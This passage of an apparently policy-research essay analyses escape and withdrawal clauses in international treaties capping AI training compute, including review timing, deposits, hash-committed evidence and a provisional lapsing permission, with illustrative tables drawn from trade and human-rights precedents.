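| Anthropic, July 2026 | Executives, board and trust | Published comparison with rivals | None specified | No stated limit; new report every 3 to 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | The withdrawing state | Extraordinary events | Twelve months' wait; loss of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Permanent |
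| Finke | The withdrawing state | Extraordinary events | Four months' wait | Permanent |

### How hard should it be to leave?

The main argument for making exit hard is that one departure could start a race. If a leading country left to build superintelligence, Scher and colleagues expect that others might follow for fear of falling behind. One departure ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships. Any party could give two years' notice without a reason, and the treaty would then end for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Stricter exit terms might not have kept Japan in the treaty, since by then it wanted a larger navy than the treaty allowed.

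Long notice also gives the other members time to persuade a departing state to stay, or to prepare for its exit. Four months is enough for a member to match an outsider that builds quickly, but it is also all the time the remaining members would have to respond if another member left.

One argument for making exit easier is that governments may refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave, especially when their views of AI's risks and benefits could change within a year. Finke adds that a member with too little freedom may break the rules. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so a violator would mainly risk its reputation. Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements implies a similar limit on the penalty for using an escape clause.

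Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that the losses from leaving an agreement could deter governments from joining it. Under their proposal, members could keep running existing AI services on monitored chips, while the coalition would try to keep advanced chips away from outsiders and stop them from building dangerous AI. A government that refused to join would therefore face much the same losses as one that left. The proposal works only if the coalition can find and control chips in countries that have not agreed to inspections.

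Both proposals treat a capable outsider as a serious danger, and they differ mainly on how members should respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably hold off the next competitor for a couple of years. They propose stopping the outsider, by force if necessary, so that members have no need to leave. Finke assumes that members may be unable to stop it and lets them leave to compete. He says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

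Neither proposal deals easily with the departure of the United States or China. The coalition could threaten a small country's data centres with sabotage or air strikes, but the same threat against a nuclear power would risk a far larger war. A short notice period would give the remaining members only four months before one of the two strongest AI developers was free of every limit.

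## Which checks could deter false emergencies in an AI agreement

No treaty limiting AI training is in force, so the evidence on false emergencies comes from escape clauses in older agreements.

| Case | Price | Time limit | Reviewer | Timing | If the claim fails | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT safeguards, 1947-94 | Compensation or retaliation | None fixed | Other members | After | Nothing automatic | Compensation in 20 of 150 actions, 18 of them before 1970 |
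| WTO safeguards | Often none for three years | Eight years, ten for developing countries | Panel, then appeal | After | Withdrawal or retaliation | American steel tariffs ended after 625 days |
| Security tariffs since 2018 | None | None | Panel | After | Nothing while an appeal is pending | Tariffs still in force |
| Payments restrictions | None | None fixed | Committee advised by the IMF, sometimes a panel | After | Removal, if a panel rules | India took almost four years; the 2026 surcharge expired first |
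| Methyl bromide | None | Regular reapproval | Technical committee, then the parties | Before | No new supply | American requests ended by 2017 |
| European derogations | Damages if the derogation fails | None | National courts, then Strasbourg | After | Finding of a violation | Judges rejected measures more often than emergencies |
| UN Covenant derogations | None | None fixed | Expert committee | After | No binding ruling | Abuses rose in autocracies that gave notice |

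Except with methyl bromide, the state normally acted before its claim was reviewed, so slow review helped it whether or not the claim was true. Reviewers did best with facts that outsiders could check, such as currency reserves or the terms of a detention law.

The cases differ most in what a late ruling could undo. The United States could stop collecting its steel tariffs immediately, but no court could rerun the votes that Türkiye held under emergency rule. How these checks would work for AI is an inference, and it depends partly on whether a late ruling could undo the training of a model, as it could the tariffs but not the votes.

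### A false claim under a cap on training

In a hypothetical case, several states have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. One of them falsely claims that a country outside the agreement is about to exceed the cap. It then invokes an escape clause and starts its own four-month training run above the cap.

When the run ends, the state has a better model than any other member. Finke points out that a cap on computing power does not stop improvements in data and algorithms, so the others can still catch up. If they do so two years after the run began, the state has an advantage for 20 months, from month 4 to month 24, unless reviewers shorten it. If reviewers reject the claim, they can order the state to delete the model or let the other members train equivalents, which takes four months.

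The three review periods in the table roughly match those of the 1971 GATT working party, the 2026 payments committee and the 2002-03 steel dispute.

| Length of review | State of the run at the ruling | Advantage kept if the state deletes the model | Advantage kept if the others train their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A quarter complete | None | None, as the run stops |
| 6 months | Finished 2 months ago | 2 of 20 months (10%) | 6 of 20 months (30%) |
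| 21 months | Finished 17 months ago | 17 of 20 months (85%) | All 20 months (100%) |

A one-month review stops the training run before the model is finished. If the review takes six months, the state already has a finished model, but deleting it still removes most of the advantage. If the review takes 21 months, deleting the model removes little advantage.

A state with four times as many chips could finish the same training run in about a month, so even the fastest review in the table would come too late. A treaty could avoid this by limiting how much computation a state may use before the ruling, instead of how many weeks it may train.

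The other members also need time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries and calculates how long one has to react if the other secretly resumes. The figures are illustrative, not estimates. In the main example, the country that resumes starts six months behind, with less computing power, and needs 12 months to overtake a rival that stays paused. The time to respond shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips, even though neither develops a better model.

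| Country that resumes | At the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, less computing power | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A state that uses an escape clause acts openly, but if the other members must stay paused until reviewers rule, the review uses up the time they have to restart. In Gan's main example, a six-month review would come soon enough in the first year but too late after two years. Between countries with equal computing power, it would be too late from the start. A 21-month review would be too late in every case in the table. A one-month review would be soon enough in all of them, though in the tightest case the other members would have about a week left to restart.

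Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, so the time to respond might shrink more slowly than Gan's assumption implies. A treaty that limited chip production would slow the decline further.

### Compensation when the gain lasts

Rosendorff and Milner assume that the gain from an escape clause ends with the period in which a state uses it. That assumption fits a tariff, but a trained AI model may give its owner an advantage for years.

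A small extension of their model allows for this. Let s be what the lead adds in each later period while the treaty survives, and a what it adds in each later period if the treaty breaks down. Usually a will be larger, because a lead matters more in an open race than among states that still accept limits. As before, B is the gain in the first period, k the price of escape, d the weight on the next period, and V and N the value per period with the treaty and after a breakdown. The state's options are then worth:

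- escape, pay and return: B − k + [d/(1−d)](V + s)
- leave for good: B + [d/(1−d)](N + a)

The highest price that the state would pay instead of leaving is

K = [d/(1−d)](V − N + s − a).

If the lead is worth more outside the treaty than inside it, this ceiling is lower than in the original model. The price needed to deter a false claim also rises, because an escape now brings B + [d/(1−d)]s. The table keeps the earlier values (d = 0.8 and V − N = 3) for a false claim that brings 2 in the first period.

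| Kind of lead | s | a | Price must exceed | Price can be at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with a tariff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Lasting, equally useful inside and outside | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Lasting, more useful outside | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Lasting, much more useful outside | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

No price works in the last row. In general, a workable price exists only if B is smaller than [d/(1−d)](V − N − a), which is also the condition for the state to prefer complying to leaving. If a lead outside the treaty is valuable enough, the state would therefore rather leave than comply, whatever the price of escape.

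The extension assumes that the lead lasts forever, which may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But the developers of those open-weight models were free to train larger ones, unlike members bound by a cap. Even a short lead could be decisive if its owner used it to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's defences.

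The size of the prize also determines how quickly the others must catch a cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a simple game about chips with built-in security devices that can prove how their owners have used them. An agreement is stable in this game if three conditions hold:

- Detection is fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less.
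- States expect at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination.
- Winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much to them as a balance of power.

With these figures, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, roughly the same as staying in the agreement, if losing is worth nothing. If winning were worth 3, the cheat's chance of winning would have to be below about 37 percent to make cheating worth less than staying, so the others would have to detect it much sooner.

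A state could post a deposit in advance and lose it if reviewers rejected its claim or if it left the treaty. In the last row of the table, a deposit above 2 would make complying better than leaving. With a much more valuable lead, say a = 20, the deposit would have to exceed 70. If reviewers wrongly rejected one true claim in five, an honest state with a deposit of 70 would lose an average of 14 per true claim. That is as much as the rare shock in the original example was worth, so it might not dare to use the clause.

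*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers deposits for the related purpose of reassuring other countries that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that a state due to get its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to break its promise. A sum that is large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer, and such a country might also take the deposit back by force.

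Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead of money. The United States could keep many chips in a country it has little control over and continue using them remotely, so it would not need them returned. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest call such schemes speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to one today. A deposit of chips could also help deter false emergencies, because a state that lost its chips would be less able to train its next model.

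The harmed states could also rebalance by exceeding the cap themselves, but this is more dangerous than a retaliatory tariff. In Gan's game, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries stay paused, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. On those numbers, rebalancing would restore the harmed state's position but double everyone's risk.

Access to the new AI model might be a better form of compensation. A state that really fears an outsider loses little by sharing the model with its treaty partners, but a state that wants to get ahead of those partners no longer has a reason to escape. In the extended pricing model, sharing reduces the lead, so the price of escape can be lower. No historical case tests this idea, and sharing would leave more governments holding a dangerous model that could be stolen from any of them.

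### Why a time limit is not enough

The American surcharge of 2026 expired before the reviewers had reached a conclusion. The expiry date worked because a government stops collecting a tariff when its legal basis ends, although the administration then found another legal basis. An expiry date would be less effective for AI training, because the state in the example would already have its model when its four-month permission to train expired.

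The treaty would therefore have to limit use of the model as well. When the emergency ended, the state would have to shut the model down and either delete it or hand it over. Inspectors can watch a data centre, but a model is a set of files, so they could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

Deleting the files would also not erase what the developers had learned. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use much of their research computing before the final run, to test ideas at different scales, produce synthetic data and train models that they never release. A state that declared a false emergency could do the same, and its researchers would remember which methods worked. Even with the one-month review, the state would keep some of this knowledge. The percentages in the example are therefore minimums.

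The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. An escape clause could likewise allow one specified training run and no other experiments. Inspectors would probably notice large unauthorised experiments more easily than small ones.

A waiting period has the same weakness as an expiry date, because a state that gains a lasting lead the first time it invokes the escape clause may not need to invoke it again.

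### Reasons that others can check

In the example, the state has to show that an outsider is about to exceed the cap. Part of that claim can be checked against physical evidence, because the outsider needs thousands of chips, a building and a large supply of electricity, all of which are easier to observe than a government's intentions. Scher and colleagues expect states to look for chips using supply chain records, data on power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers.

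Most work on verification addresses how a cooperative state can prove its own compliance, rather than how to check a claimed emergency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a state could declare its large computing clusters and show that it uses them only for permitted activities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate AI chips and confirm that known ones are not being used for a large training run. A state outside the agreement, however, has no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors.

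*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews existing proposals and finds that they focus more on keeping controlled computing capacity from escaping an agreement's controls than on detecting capacity outside them. It adds that dangerous AI may need less computing power over time, which would let more actors break an agreement. False claims about outsiders would then become more plausible and harder to disprove.

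A government may also have good evidence that it cannot publish. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a partial solution, designed for nuclear disarmament in North Korea. North Korea would list all its nuclear sites but publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the list. Changing the list would change the code, so the government could not alter it later without being detected. It could then reveal one site at a time and prove that each had been on the original list, without disclosing the others.

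A state invoking an escape clause for AI could publish, on the first day, the hash of a file containing its evidence, including the outsider's data centre, the number of chips and the expected date of the training run. A small group of reviewers could see the most sensitive pages at once, and other members could see them once disclosure no longer endangered the source. The hash would expose any later change to the file, so the state could not secretly revise its evidence after inspectors or satellites contradicted it.

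The hash would not show that the file was true, since a government can also commit to a forgery. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to confirm what North Korea declares, but the outsider in the example would probably refuse inspections. The commitment helps most if the file contains predictions that other states can test for themselves, such as the month when the data centre will start drawing power.

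Reviewers can also examine the escaping state's response, as the Strasbourg court often does. Suppose the state says that the outsider has 50,000 chips, then uses 200,000 similar chips for the same length of time. Its run is four times larger than the threat it describes, and reviewers can establish this from its data centre without seeing secret intelligence. If the state refused inspectors or kept the model from its treaty partners, they could also ask why. A state that chose a modest run and accepted inspection could still deceive reviewers, but it would gain less.

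### Approval before or after the run

If the state in the example needed prior approval, it would gain nothing from a false claim unless the reviewers believed the claim. The methyl bromide record supports requiring prior approval, but growers could apply years ahead, while a state responding to a rival's training run may have only months.

In another version of the example, the claim is true. The outsider starts building in month 0, finishes construction four months later (the fastest time Finke found), and finishes training its model by month 8. A treaty member discovers the project in month 2 and asks for permission to start its own four-month run. With a one-month review, the member finishes in month 7, one month ahead of the outsider. With a six-month review it finishes in month 12, four months behind, and with a 21-month review it finishes in month 27.

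Slow review is harmful whether it comes before or after a training run. Honest states fall behind a competitor outside the agreement if they have to wait for the review, and dishonest states keep most of what they gain if they can train first.

If an AI treaty required consensus to approve an emergency claim, one member could veto a rival's true claim because it wanted the rival to fall behind. A majority vote or an independent panel would reduce this danger, though large states might not accept either.

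An honest state might also hesitate to invoke an escape clause if it had to pay for the whole investigation. Beshkar and Bond note that their results on costly verification still hold if other countries pay part of the cost. Members of an AI treaty could therefore fund its reviewers jointly without encouraging false claims, provided that the reviewers could establish whether a claim was true, as the model assumes.

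### A provisional escape that lapses

A combination of these checks could let a state act immediately without letting it finish. It might work as follows:

1. The state names the outsider, publishes a hash of its evidence and posts a deposit.
2. It starts training at once in a data centre with inspectors present, but may use only a quarter of the computation that the full run needs.
3. A panel has one month to rule. Permission lapses unless a majority confirms the claim.
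4. If the panel rejects the claim, the state deletes the partly trained model and loses its deposit.
5. If the panel confirms it, the run continues at a size that matches the outsider's, and inspectors keep control of the finished model's files.

In the example with a true claim, the state starts in month 2 and finishes in month 6, two months before the outsider. In the example with a false claim, the state has to stop with a quarter of a model finished. If the panel took six months, the honest state would be idle from month 3 to month 8 and finish in month 11. Delay would hurt the claimant, as it did with methyl bromide, so the claimant would have good reason to submit its evidence quickly.

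The emergency allowance for methyl bromide and the EU AI Act's rule on urgent police use are precedents for parts of this design. In both cases, the state has much less to gain from a false claim than it would from one that allowed a major training run.

A waiting period between emergency claims would help prevent a state from claiming four emergencies in a row, training for a month each time and ending up with a complete model. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the state did not resume training from a hidden copy of the partly trained model.

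Suitably designed chips could enforce the lapse automatically by stopping once they had used the provisional allowance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe security processors that could provide reliable information about a chip's past and future behaviour. The technology is still a proposal, and rival states would have to trust its manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them.

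A panel with only a month would make mistakes. Suppose it judges 80 percent of claims correctly, whether they are true or false, and 10 claims in every 100 are true. It would confirm 8 true claims and 18 false ones, so most of the claims it confirmed would be false. A state should therefore remain under inspection after the panel confirms its claim. If deterrence worked, fewer governments would make false claims, and a larger share of the confirmed claims would be true.

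A review panel can deter false emergencies even if it is sometimes wrong. In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of exposure in time is enough to deter a country from secretly resuming development, because it would lose most of what it hoped to gain if exposed. But at that rate, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would need a much higher chance of timely exposure than one meant only to make cheating unprofitable on average.

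### States strong enough to ignore a ruling

The United States kept its security tariffs after four WTO panels ruled against them, and Türkiye kept Osman Kavala in prison after three judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would have far more reason to ignore a ruling. No deposit or inspection could stop the United States or China from training a model if it was determined to.

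But the other members still have to decide how to respond when a powerful state trains above the cap and claims an emergency. Without a review, they cannot judge the claim. They may wait while a false claimant gets ahead, or start a race in response to a true claim. A ruling would help them choose a response and coordinate it. The EU timed its steel retaliation to a ruling, but retaliation over AI would be much riskier, so it is only an inference that a ruling would coordinate governments there too.

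A ruling deters false emergencies only if the other countries would act on it. In Gan's baseline game, a country that learns of a rival's breakout resumes its own development, because doing so recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 and loses only 0.8 through spending and added danger. In Gan's underlying scenario, the risks are much higher, with an immediate race having an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the country would rather stay paused. Its rival can predict this, so the prospect of exposure doesn't deter it. The threat to resume becomes believable after about six months, because safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. At the baseline cost of monitoring, however, the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

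Members therefore need ways to respond without joining a race. They could stop selling the offender chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions, or protect their own systems against its new model. Such measures would do more harm to a country that imports its chips than to one that makes its own.

A ruling in the powerful state's favour could be just as valuable. If the panel confirms that an outsider is about to exceed the cap, the other members have less reason to treat that state's use of the escape clause as the end of the treaty. They can keep their own limits while it responds, or join it in putting pressure on the outsider. A powerful government that expected to need their restraint would have some reason to submit its evidence, even if nobody could force it to obey the panel.
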